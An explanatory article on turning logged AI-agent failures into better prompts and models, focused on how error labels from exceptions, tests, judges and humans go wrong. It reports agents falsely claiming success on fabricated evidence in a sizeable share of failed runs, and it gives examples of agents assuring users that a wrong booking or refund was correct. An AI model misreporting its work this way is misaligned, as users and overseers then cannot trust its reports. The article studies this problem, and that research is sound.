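# Using logged agent failures to improve prompts and models: learning from noisy error labels

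## What agent traces, error labels and feedback loops are

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. The model itself only writes text, and a program around it, the *harness*, acts on that text. When the model writes a structured request to run a search or edit a file (a *tool call*), the harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the model writes its next step. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts everything except the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as part of the harness, including the instructions, the tools, the memory and the rules for what the model sees at each step.

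A *run* is one attempt at one task, and a *trace* is the stored record of a run. A heavily used agent produces thousands of traces, many of them from runs that went badly. Developers would like to use the traces of bad runs to improve the agent, either by rewriting its instructions or by retraining the model. But a person or program first has to judge which runs went badly, and that judgment is often wrong.

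### One run and its trace

In an invented example, a user asks an agent on 20 April 2026 to book the first train to York on the day of her meeting there. The agent calls a calendar tool, which returns the date 05/06/2026. The meeting is on 5 June, but the agent reads the date as 6 May in its written reasoning. It searches for trains on 6 May, buys a ticket for the 07:02 and gets a confirmation number, with no errors from any tool. It then tells the user that her train is booked.

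The trace holds the request, the reasoning, three tool calls with their results, and the final answer. Many systems log more. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such records and lists timestamps, token counts, costs and the agent's permissions among the things developers may store. It also warns that a detailed log may not be sufficient evidence. In the train run, for example, the trace contains both "05/06/2026" and "6 May", but nothing in it shows whether the calendar puts the day or the month first.

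Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the *outcome*, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. In the train example, even that check is too weak, because the reservation exists but is for the wrong day.

### Where error labels come from

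An *error label* marks a run, or one step in it, as failed. The easiest source is the exception, the error message that a program raises when something breaks. Exceptions work well for ordinary software but rather badly for agents. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that an agent can fail without raising an exception, as the train agent did. Error messages also appear in successful runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks and found visible error signals in 74% of the successful runs and 72% of the failed ones. The presence of an error signal is therefore almost useless as a label for the whole run. However, the agent acted on at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

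Automatic tests check the outcome with code. They are fast and repeatable but can reject good work that isn't in the expected form. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because the harness also changed, better labels may not explain the whole increase.

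When no exact test exists, developers use a *judge*, a language model with grading instructions. Judges can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from call to call, and Anthropic advises checking them closely against human experts. *The agent improvement loop starts with a trace* (Crowder, 2026), a guide from the tracing company LangChain, gives the example of a legal research agent that cites plausible but inaccurate precedents. A judge may well miss this error, and catching it requires a reviewer who knows the law.

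Human reviewers are the usual standard for checking the other sources, but they also disagree with each other. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students marked 931 runs of phone-operating agents as success or failure. Two to four students reviewed each run, with access to video, screenshots and the agent's reasoning. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average.

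Users' reactions are another source of feedback. *SIRCA* (2026) lists three: correcting a wrong value, rejecting a response and pointing out an omitted action. Its method starts from such a complaint and works back through the trace to the likely cause. Anthropic notes that explicit feedback is sparse, comes from a self-selected group and rarely explains what went wrong. Behaviour without a comment is even harder to interpret. If the traveller cancels her ticket, the agent may have got the date wrong, or the meeting may have moved.

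### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A *false failure* is a sound run or step labeled as a failure. A run that booked the right day becomes a false failure if the system treats every cancellation as a mistake. A *missed failure* is a failed run or step labeled as sound. The train run becomes a missed failure if the only test is whether a reservation exists. Papers often use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, so readers have to check each time whether "positive" means a success or an error.

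Agents fairly often report success on failed runs, and these failures can be missed. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs. Most of this fabrication (84%) began at or after the point from which the run never recovered. A judge that relies on the closing message will pass many such runs. Labelers can also disagree about how to classify these messages. For *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a human annotator and GPT-5 sorted the endings of 200 failed runs into false success, honest failure and ambiguous, and they agreed on 83.5% of them.

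### Did it fail, at which step, and why?

A label may answer any of these questions, and a correct answer to one doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the next. The train run failed, and the step at fault was the search, where the model's reasoning turned 05/06 into 6 May, although the harm came from the purchase. The error had two causes. The model assumed a date order without checking it, which suggests adding a line to the instructions, and the calendar tool returned a date that can be read in two ways, which suggests fixing the tool.

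*Failure attribution* means deciding which step or component caused a run to fail. *Agent System Operations* (2026) defines it as finding the component that caused an anomaly and the point where the anomaly first occurred, as distinct from its later symptoms. A label that attributes the failure to the purchase step is correct that the run failed, but it contains two step-level errors because it marks a sound step as failed and leaves the failed step unmarked.

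An agent's mistake can go unnoticed for many steps. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to change into a code repository's folder. The command failed without a message, the agent built an entire website in the wrong place, and the first error appeared at step 23. A model drafted these step labels in hindsight, and two people checked each one against the full trace. "Unrecoverable" means only that the agent did not recover, since nobody reran the task from that point.

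The same annotators sorted the decisive errors by cause. In 57.9% of them, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Missing knowledge or skill caused 32.8%, and the environment caused 9.4%. An error in one step does not always make the run fail, since 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered.

### The loop, and what it can change

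Developers record an agent's runs, label them, select the ones worth learning from, change the agent, test the new version and deploy it. They then repeat the process with the new traces. At scale, they have to be selective because nobody can read every run, but choosing the runs that look worst also tends to pick up mislabeled ones.

OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) demonstrates most of this loop on a small scale. Its agent answers questions about a fictional company that an investor might buy, using documents that were written to conflict. For example, the board's slides give annual recurring revenue as $43.0 million, while the finance department's table gives $36.9 million. The notebook records five runs, adds comments from a human and from a model, and turns the comments into automatic tests. An optimisation program then ranks possible changes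 to the harness and writes instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to carry out. A developer can approve the result or let the system merge it automatically. OpenAI describes human approval as a common starting point, with more automation as trust in the tests grows.

The change can be made to the text the model reads or to the model's weights. The text includes the *prompt*, which is the set of instructions the model receives in every run. A *skill* is a file of instructions that the agent loads when a task requires it, such as one on rail bookings. A *lesson* is a stored rule drawn from past runs, for example that this calendar puts the day before the month. Often a language model called a *reflector* reads traces and drafts proposed changes to the text.

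Several training methods change the model's weights. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce example runs, such as a corrected version of the York booking. *Preference training* uses pairs of a better and a worse response to make the better one more likely. *Reinforcement learning* has the model attempt tasks and reinforces what it did in the attempts that scored well. According to *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026), model developers mostly use agent failures to update the weights, by building training environments from them.

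### Where the methods come from

Going back over past mistakes selectively is older than language-model agents. In reinforcement learning, programs already kept a memory of past steps and replayed them at random during training. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replayed the surprising ones more often. Their measure of surprise is the temporal-difference error δ. It is the gap between the value that the program had predicted for a situation and what it then got, namely the reward plus its estimate for the next situation. In the simpler of their two versions, record *i* has priority *p*ᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε, where the small constant ε keeps every record in play, and the program draws it with probability

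$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

At α = 0 every record is equally likely to be drawn, and a larger α gives more weight to surprising records. The method beat random replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. Schaul and colleagues drew records by chance instead of always taking the most surprising one, partly because the greedy version keeps returning to a small set of records and is sensitive to noise, since a reward that is wrong by accident looks like a large surprise. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same formula for training language models.

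In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model learn from written notes instead of weight updates. After a failed attempt, the model reads its own trace, writes a note on what to do differently and tries the same task again using the note. This raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. Shinn and colleagues attributed the difference to errors in the pass/fail labels, which came from tests the agent wrote itself. Of the solutions that passed these tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The agent submits a solution once it passes, so it has no chance to correct these errors. Of the MBPP solutions that failed the tests, 59% were in fact correct. Shinn and colleagues consider these false failures less harmful, since the agent may notice that the test is wrong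 and keep its code. That is reasonable when a note is used for one retry of one task, but less reassuring when the advice is reused on other tasks.

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that gives such advice. A model compares failed and successful runs at the same task, looks for patterns across successes, and edits a list of rules by adding, rewording and voting on them. A new rule starts with a count of two and is deleted if the count reaches zero, which gives some protection against rules drawn from misleading runs. The agent then got a single try at unseen tasks, using these rules and examples of past successes. Its success rate rose from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA, which asks questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. When the model also used Reflexion-style notes to write the rules, the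 HotpotQA success rate was only 29%, possibly because some of the notes contained hallucinations. Since the rules are in plain language, a person can find a bad one and delete it.

### Why held-out tasks

*Held-out tasks* are tasks that developers use neither for learning nor for choosing between candidate changes. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a gain carries over to such tasks. Their reflector rewrote the prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations. On the 24 tasks used to pick the best version, the average score rose from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 held-out tasks about topics the optimiser had never seen, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain about 40% as large.

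Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection. A noisy judge scored seven candidate prompts on 24 tasks, and the top scorer in such a comparison is usually lucky as well as good. Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were an answer key to training questions, but the key earned no extra reward even on the questions it answered, which counts against memorisation as the cause.

Scoring every round of changes on the same tasks makes this worse. Xia and colleagues note that each new proposal then depends on earlier measurements of those tasks, so the search gradually fits their quirks. In their comparison on office-type work, several earlier methods improved on the tasks they learned from but did worse than the original harness on other benchmarks. Their own method limits the size of each edit and rejects edits that contain task names or answers. It gained 6.0 points on the coding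 benchmark it learned from and 1.8 on another. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) also reports that gains under training conditions often carry over only partly to unfamiliar ones.

A gain on held-out tasks does not establish that the traces caused it. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* compares lessons that a model wrote with and without access to failure traces. On held-out tool-use tasks, a neutral note led to higher scores than either set of lessons, though most of those tasks had scoring defects.

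## Storing and ranking production traces: Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry is a platform for building and running agents. In November 2026 Microsoft described a feature called Skill Optimization, which reads the traces of agents in daily use and writes skills from them. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asked a retail support agent to cancel a $33.00 order. The order was four hours old and its status was still "processing". The agent replied that cancelling was free and promised a full refund. But its instructions set a $5 fee for cancelling more than two hours after ordering, which left only $28.00 to refund.

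No system logged an error, and the agent responded at normal speed. The only record of the mistake was the trace, and other traces from that week contained it too. To fix it by hand, a developer would have to find these runs among the ordinary ones, see what they have in common and write an instruction that doesn't break the runs that already work. According to Komma and colleagues, most teams do this only after an incident.

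### From a forgotten fee to a new skill

Skill Optimization starts with a limited sample of recent traces, any feedback on them, and the agent's existing skills. It labels each trace "acceptable" or "needs improvement". A language model called the analyst then writes a lesson from the trace and must quote the trace as evidence. The software drops any quotation it can't find in the trace, then any lesson with no quotations left. Komma and colleagues are strict about this because they think a wrong lesson does more harm than a missing one.

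The quotation check catches evidence that the analyst made up, but not wrong labels. Suppose the shop waives the fee when an item is out of stock, and the agent correctly refunds another customer in full. If the system labels that run "needs improvement", the analyst may write that the agent must always charge $5, and it can quote the full refund word for word in support. The lesson would pass the check but make the agent worse.

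ExpeL, the 2023 system described above, compared failed and successful attempts at the same task, which is rarely possible in production because the same question seldom comes up twice. Skill Optimization instead sets each trace beside others from the same batch with the opposite label, and tells the analyst to ignore the topic and compare how the answers were put together. Komma and colleagues find the comparison most useful for answers with the right content in the wrong form, such as those with a missing field or steps out of order. The forgotten fee is a content error, so the comparison may not have helped much there.

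A planner model then reads all the lessons and the existing skills, and looks for the smallest change that would fix the pattern. It can update several skills at once or create new ones, and it gives a reason for each change. The lesson about the fee became part of a skill's section on cancellation requests. The agent's main instructions don't change, and the agent sees only a short description of the skill until it needs the rest for a task.

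If the team has set up an evaluation, the system compares the agent with and without the new skill on traces it didn't learn from. Every candidate skill also goes through quality checks and a security scan. The scan seems sensible, since customers could try to plant instructions in the text that traces record. Accepted skills are saved as versions that nobody can edit. The system never attaches a skill to a live agent. The developer decides whether to use it and can go back to the previous version.

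Microsoft reports that the learned skills raised scores by an average of 9.2 points on internal benchmarks that imitate common business tasks. The largest gain on questions that were new to the agents was 19.9 points. Real traffic is more varied, and its labels are probably less reliable, so the gains there could well be smaller. For teams without their own evaluation, the system also writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria for grading the agent's answers. Microsoft says the rubric correctly indicated whether the agent had improved in 31 of 35 runs. That is encouraging, but detecting an improvement is easier than measuring its size.

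### What a stored record needs

None of this works if the trace omits the evidence. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues count an operation's inputs and results as recorded only if the log includes their content, not just identifiers, timestamps and a status. If the log of the cancelled order had only those fields, the agent would appear to have answered promptly and without errors.

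The table below sketches a fuller record of that run, with invented entries.

| What to store | Entry for the cancelled order | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | run 8841 | Ties all the steps to one run |
| Messages | The request, the policy, the reply | Contain the evidence of the mistake |
| Tool call identifier | call 3 | Matches each result to its request |
| Tool name and arguments | cancel order; refund 33.00 | Show what the agent did |
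| Tool result | "cancelled" | Shows what the agent learned from the call |
| Model requested and model used | general name; dated version | Reveal a change of model |
| Versions of instructions and tools | instructions 12; tools 5 | Reveal whether someone has already fixed the fault |
| Label | needs improvement | Puts the run in the failure pile |
| Source of the label | judge, grading prompt 4 | Lets developers redo the labels of a bad judge |

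OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and it includes agreed field names for generative AI. It records each operation, such as a model call, as a *span*, and the spans of a run make up the trace. Because the format is shared, developers can move traces between products. For example, an agent that runs outside Foundry can send its traces to Application Insights, Microsoft's monitoring service, and developers can then evaluate the agent in Foundry, as Microsoft's *Register an agent that runs outside Foundry* (2026) explains.

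A team that keeps the default settings may store too little. The required and recommended fields for a model call in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include the operation name, the model, the token counts and, if the call ended in an error, the error type. The messages, system instructions and tool definitions are optional, and a developer has to switch them on. With only the defaults, the record of the cancelled order would contain neither the policy nor the promise of $33.00, so a judge couldn't find the mistake in it and an analyst couldn't quote it.

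OpenTelemetry warns that the text is likely to contain personal information, which is a reason to leave it out. Foundry removes private content by default when it turns traces into test datasets (Microsoft, 2026). Developers should check what this removes, since the same details may be the evidence of a mistake. For instance, it is hard to tell that an agent booked the wrong day if the trace has no dates.

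Identifiers matter most when an agent makes several tool calls at once. In OpenTelemetry's example, a model asks for the weather in Paris, and the result, "rainy, 57°F", has the same identifier as the request. Without identifiers, a developer who sees three requests and three results has to guess which belong together. Outcomes that arrive days later, such as a complaint, also need identifiers because they can easily be attached to the wrong run.

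The requested model and the model that answered need separate fields, because a developer may ask for "gpt-4" and get an answer from "gpt-4-0613". If the provider moves the general name to a newer model, the agent's behaviour can change even though the developer has changed nothing. The instructions also need a version number, but OpenTelemetry's fields for a model call have no place for one, although they can hold the full text. Microsoft's dataset tool can restrict a sample to one version of the agent, which avoids writing lessons about faults that a later version has already fixed.

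OpenTelemetry advises against storing tool definitions by default because they can be large, but they can greatly affect an agent's success rate. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the definitions of a set of tools in up to 32 ways, for example by merging or splitting tools. With the tasks and possible actions unchanged, success rates ranged from 0% to 97%, and two commercial models each varied by 32 points. A version number for the tool definitions takes almost no space and would at least show that they had changed.

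Each label also needs a record of its source. OpenTelemetry has fields for an evaluation's label and score, with "pass" and "fail" among the example labels. But Microsoft points out that changing the judge's instructions or the pass mark shifts the scores even if the agent behaves as before. If developers record which judge and grading prompt produced each label, they can find and redo the affected ones. It also helps to store a human's label beside the judge's instead of replacing the judge's, since the disagreements show how often the judge is wrong.

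Reasoning is harder to store, because a log can contain only what the model's provider exposes. This may be the full text, a summary or just a token count. Wang and colleagues count reasoning as recorded only if the agent explicitly gives it, for example as a plan or a rationale. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.41 of the conventions added a field for reasoning tokens, but a count can't show where the reasoning went wrong. A summary may be enough to show that the agent never mentioned the fee, but it is weaker evidence of why, because it may leave out the passage where the agent considered the policy.

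The conventions are also still changing. According to Greptime, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and version 1.38 added an evaluation event and more detail on tool calls. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, and they were still not stable in October 2026. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, warns that a dashboard that filters by an old field name can lose part of its data without reporting an error. A search for failed runs that uses an old field name could likewise miss every run from the newest version of the agent.

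### Which failures to fix first

When Microsoft's dataset tool has to limit the size of a sample, it filters out repetitive messages and picks varied conversations using MinHash, a fast way to estimate how much two texts overlap. This saves reading time, but the sample no longer shows how common each problem is. A developer who wants to rank problems by frequency has to count them before filtering.

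Frequency alone is a poor guide, because a common problem may be trivial or impossible to fix with new instructions. A simple estimate of the benefit of a change is

$$\text{benefit} = n \times c \times r$$

where *n* is the number of runs with the problem, *c* is the cost of each one, and *r* is the share that the change would fix. Suppose that the shop's agent forgets the $5 fee 300 times a week, and that a clearer instruction would prevent 80% of these mistakes. The benefit is 300 × $5 × 0.8 = $1,200 a week. Suppose it also cancels the wrong order 20 times a week, at $100 each, but an instruction would prevent only 30% of these cases. That benefit is $600, so the fee should come first, although the wrong cancellations cost more in total. If a shipping tool also times out in 1,000 runs, that is the most frequent problem of all, but no instruction will repair it. Some harms, such as leaking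 a customer's data, don't fit this sum and should go to the top of the list anyway.

The hardest number to estimate is *r*, and Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (2026) describes one way to estimate it. Foundry groups recurring behaviours in the traces into "insights", which Microsoft treats as findings to investigate, not proven faults. After the developer chooses which insights to work on, the system turns the recorded conversations into scenarios for a simulated user and first runs them with the unchanged agent. Some failures don't recur, because the model's answers vary, the data has changed or the simulation misses something important. Only failures that recur count when the system tests a fix, so problems that would have disappeared anyway aren't credited to it.

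This can leave occasional failures out of the test. If the agent forgets the fee in one of ten similar conversations, the agent will usually remember the fee in a single replay. The replay also runs the agent's real tools, so testing the new cancellation skill could cancel real orders. Microsoft recommends read-only access or separate test resources.

Microsoft advises developers to first check for an outage, a change in what users ask for, or a change in the grader. An insight can also result from a broken tool or missing data, which need their own repairs.

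### STRACE: removing redundant traces and irrelevant steps

A collection of failed runs contains many near-duplicates, and each run contains many steps unrelated to its failure. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, July 2026), a paper mostly from Microsoft Research, presents STRACE, a method that removes these near-duplicates and irrelevant steps before a model proposes changes. STRACE can handle agents made up of several modules with separate instructions. One test agent repairs proofs that Rust programs are correct. When the proof checker rejects the code, a router chooses one of 35 repair actions and a specialised module carries it out, for up to 20 attempts.

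STRACE first uses a language model to read the agent's source code and list which modules use another module's output and which modules decide whether another one runs.

Next, the system chooses traces. It works out the log format from a single trace and writes a program that extracts the same facts from all the others: whether the run succeeded, which modules reported errors and in what order the modules ran. For each module *i*, it then estimates

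$$P(\text{run fails} \mid \text{module } i \text{ reports an error})$$

Chang and colleagues call this severity. It separates errors that usually make a run fail from errors that agents recover from. This distinction is useful because the study of coding agents above found that error messages are about as common in successful runs as in failed ones. Severity doesn't measure how much a failure harms the user. STRACE also looks for patterns in the order of modules, such as loops and dead ends. It groups similar failures and keeps a few examples from each group. In one test, it reduced 200 cases to 25 traces, five for each of five modules.

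The system then shortens each trace by following the map backwards from the step where the failure became visible and keeping only the steps that could have influenced that step. If the agent explored several independent approaches, this removes the ones that didn't lead to the failure. A model reads the remaining steps and decides which module first went wrong.

Finally, STRACE groups the shortened traces by the module at fault and writes general rules into that module's instructions. One rule for the proof agent was to try a different type of repair after two or three rejections of the same type.

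Chang and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA, WebArena (where agents carry out tasks on websites) and VeruSAGE-Bench (which contains the Rust proofs). They compared it with GEPA and TextGrad, which also use a language model to rewrite prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the changes in every case.

| Success rate | Unchanged agent | Best competing method | STRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.0% | 64.4% (GEPA) | 68.5% |
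| WebArena | 10.8% | 17.3% (TextGrad) | 23.7% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | 42.5% | 47.2% (GEPA) | 58.5% |

The agents ran on GPT-4o and o4-mini, which are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, so they may have less room to improve.

The usual way to shorten a trace is truncation, which keeps only the steps around the visible failure. This can mislead a reflector because the cause may lie much earlier. In one of the proof runs, the agent called the same repair module repeatedly until it ran out of time. A reflector given only the last steps, which show just that module failing, will probably rewrite the module's instructions. Working backwards, STRACE traced the failure to the router, which had sent the problem to an unsuitable repair. The agent completed the proof once the router had better instructions. In 12 of the 25 selected traces, STRACE attributed the failure to an earlier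 module than the one where it appeared. The decisive error also usually came early in the coding runs described above, so keeping only the last ten steps would often have cut it off.

However, Chang and colleagues' tests suggest that choosing the right traces matters more than shortening them well. They removed one part of the method at a time and measured the success rate on Rust proofs and the cost of the optimisation.

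| Version | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 56% | $2.96 |
| Without the map of modules | 48% | $5.10 |
| Without trace selection | 46% | $8.45 |
| Only the step where the failure appeared | 54% | $2.88 |
| Whole traces | 54% | $5.93 |

The unchanged agent solved 48% of tasks in the same series of tests, so learning from the unselected traces was no better than leaving the agent alone. It also cost almost three times as much as the full method. Truncated traces gave a success rate only two points lower than carefully shortened ones. That difference is probably a single task, since all the percentages are even and a related test used 50 tasks. In another test, Chang and colleagues added 10% random links to the map, and the success rate rose from 56% to 62%. Random errors are unlikely to have helped, so differences of a few points here are best attributed to chance. The evidence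 that truncation misleads therefore comes mainly from individual runs like the looping repair, though shortening did halve the cost compared with whole traces.

STRACE also needs access to the agent's source code or harness, and it would have had little evidence to use in the cancelled order. No module reported an error, and the steps probably looked like those of any other cancellation. Without error messages, STRACE relies on the order of the modules and on whether the run succeeded, so the run must already be labeled as a failure. On the Rust benchmark, a proof checker provides that label. A retail agent usually has to rely on a judge, and then the traces collected as failures contain wrong labels as well as surplus text. STRACE can increase the effect of the wrong labels because it takes as many examples from a small group of false failures as from a large group of real ones.

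### Why a better agent has a worse failure pile

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and 5% of them fail. A judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the sound runs. It flags 450 of the 500 failed runs but also 475 of the 9,500 sound ones, so more than half of the flagged runs are sound. Now suppose the developers improve the agent until only 1% of its runs fail, and keep the same judge.

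| | 5% of runs fail | 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 500 | 100 |
| True failures in the pile | 450 | 90 |
| False failures in the pile | 475 | 495 |
| Missed failures | 50 | 10 |
| Share of the pile that is true | 49% | 15% |

The agent has become five times as reliable, but the pile has shrunk only from 925 runs to 585, and 495 of those are sound. If a reflector reads 20 of them at random, it will see about three real failures. In general, if *p* is the share of runs that fail, *s* the share of failures that the judge catches and *f* the share of sound runs that it wrongly flags, the true share of the pile is

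$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

As *p* falls, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second stays close to *f*. For at least half the flagged runs to be real failures at a 1% failure rate, the judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of sound runs, instead of 5%. The problem may be worse than the table shows, because an improved agent no longer makes the obvious mistakes. The remaining ones are probably harder to detect, so *s* may fall too.

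This also affects the ranking, because a judge tends to make the same mistake on similar runs. If it hasn't been given the shop's rule of waiving the fee for out-of-stock items, it may flag every correct waiver, and these runs will look like a frequent, consistent problem. As the developers fix real problems, the groups of runs with those problems get smaller, but the group of correct waivers stays the same size and moves up the list. A system that always works on the most frequent problem will eventually try to change behavior that was already correct.

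A second judge can help if it makes different mistakes. If the two judges' errors were independent, and developers kept only the runs that both flagged, they would have 81 true failures and about 25 false ones at a 1% failure rate. Two judges built on the same model, or with the same gap in their instructions, will help much less. People can also check the 585 runs that the first judge flagged, though reviewing all 10,000 usually isn't feasible. Microsoft's workflow includes a human review of labels before it changes the agent. But reviewers who look only at flagged runs will never see the 10 failures among the 9,415 runs that the first judge passed.

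Labels that mark a run as sound are much more reliable than those that mark it as a failure. At a 1% failure rate, 99.9% of the runs labeled sound are sound. This is a good reason to learn from successes as well, as Skill Optimization does when it identifies habits worth keeping.

### Sorting failures into types

Developers also need to sort failures correctly before they can rank groups of them. In their tool experiments, Liu and colleagues defined seven types of failure and gave each failed run the first type whose rule applied. For example, a run that reached the turn limit counted as a "livelock", meaning the agent was stuck in a loop. Such rules are easy to apply and consistent, but they may describe a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. The looping proof repair would also count as a livelock, although it was caused by a bad choice by the router.

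To check the rules, Liu and colleagues sampled 150 failed runs, hid the rules' answers and other clues, and asked three language models to choose one of the seven types for each run. At least two of the three models agreed on 88% of the runs. Two of the types depend on technical flags that the models couldn't see, and no model chose them, so the models couldn't check the 45 runs with these types. For the other five types, the rules matched the models' majority choice in 77% of the runs that had one.

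That figure measures agreement between rules and models, with no human check, so either side could be wrong when they differ. All of these runs had definitely failed, because the test compared the agent's actions with the correct ones. In production, some runs flagged as failures actually succeeded, and some real failures are also given the wrong type. If 77% of the 450 true failures in the example above were given the right type, only about 37% of the runs flagged as failures would be real failures with the right type, and at a 1% failure rate this would drop to 12%. Liu and colleagues use their types only to compare large groups of runs, not to explain individual runs.

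## Finding the step that caused a failure: the SWE-bench restart experiment

An agent can make the mistake that ruins a task long before anything looks wrong, as the train agent did when it misread the date. A *symptom* is a step where the failure becomes visible, for example through an error message or a failing test. The *cause* is the earlier step that made the failure likely. If an error label marks a symptom, the reflector will probably write a lesson about the symptom instead of the cause.

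In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the first mistake in agents' runs on coding, computer-use and science tasks. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but they mostly followed from an earlier error in reasoning or planning. Two annotators agreed fairly well on which step contained the first mistake, with a kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Judges did much worse, with the best of six finding the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs.

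Annotators and judges work from the text of the trace, which can't show what the agent would have done if restarted from an earlier step. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly by restarting a coding agent from the middle of its failed runs, hundreds of times per run.

### Prefix values

The *prefix value* V is the chance that the agent succeeds if it resumes from a given point in a run, with the steps it has left. If $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step *t*, the drop at that step and its share of the total loss are

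$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\Delta_t}{V(h_0)}$$

Suppose that the train agent books the right day in half of its attempts, and that tickets are non-refundable. Its failed run might look like this:

| Point in the run | V | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | | |
| Step 1: looks up the meeting | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2: searches for trains on 6 May | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
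| Step 3: buys the ticket | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

After the search, the agent still has a 10% chance of noticing its mistake, so the search accounts for 80% of the loss and the purchase for 20%. The shares in a failed run add up to 100%, and a step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share.

Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the *decisive step*. The *point of no return* is the first step from which they are 95% confident that V stays below 0.15.

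### How the restarts worked

The main agent was mini-swe-agent, a very simple harness, running the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Its tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects where tests decide whether a repair works. The agent tried each of 150 tasks eight times, with up to 100 steps per run, and succeeded in 68% of the runs. Shen and colleagues studied failures only on tasks it solved two to six times out of eight. On a task the agent almost never solves, V starts near zero and has little room to fall.

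To resume a run from step 20, the researchers had to restore the files as the agent had left them. They started a fresh container (an isolated copy of the working environment) and reran the recorded commands in order. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the original run. They ignored trivial differences, such as timestamps, but discarded the run at the first real mismatch. Of the 94 runs they tried to replay, 74% passed this check. The study included 47 runs in which the agent had failed its task.

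They then gave the agent the recorded messages up to each checkpoint and let it continue from there eight times. The checkpoints were five steps apart at first and ten steps apart later in the run. If V fell by at least 0.25 between two neighbouring checkpoints, they tested points in between to locate the drop more precisely, and ran 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. They also ran at least 16 continuations on each side of the steps that judges had marked. This took an average of 331 continuations per run, and 15,576 in total.

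In one run, the agent had to fix a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. By the end of step 5 it had read the code for the relevant class, and 9 of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. At step 6 it decided that the bug must be in a different class and searched for that one. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. The search itself was harmless, but the agent had committed to a wrong diagnosis. Three of the four main judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated this diagnosis in full, and the fourth marked step 49, a test run that passed.

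In 30 of the 47 failed runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually over many steps, which Shen and colleagues call *erosion*. In the other 17, which they call *cliffs*, a single step accounted for at least half of the drop. The decisive step came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code, so the agent was usually still reading at that point.

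### Where the judges' labels fell

The four main judges were OpenAI models using Rahman and colleagues' instructions for finding the first mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human with a software background labeled 30 of the failed runs using the same definition. The human and all the models also labeled ten successful runs without being told that the runs had succeeded.

| Labeler | Steps marked in failed runs | Marked the decisive step | Tested labels where V did not drop | Successful runs flagged |
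|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 3 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 | 3 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 | 1 | 21 of 36 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 34 | 0 | 26 of 34 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 | 1 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 10 |
| Human | 23 | 2 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

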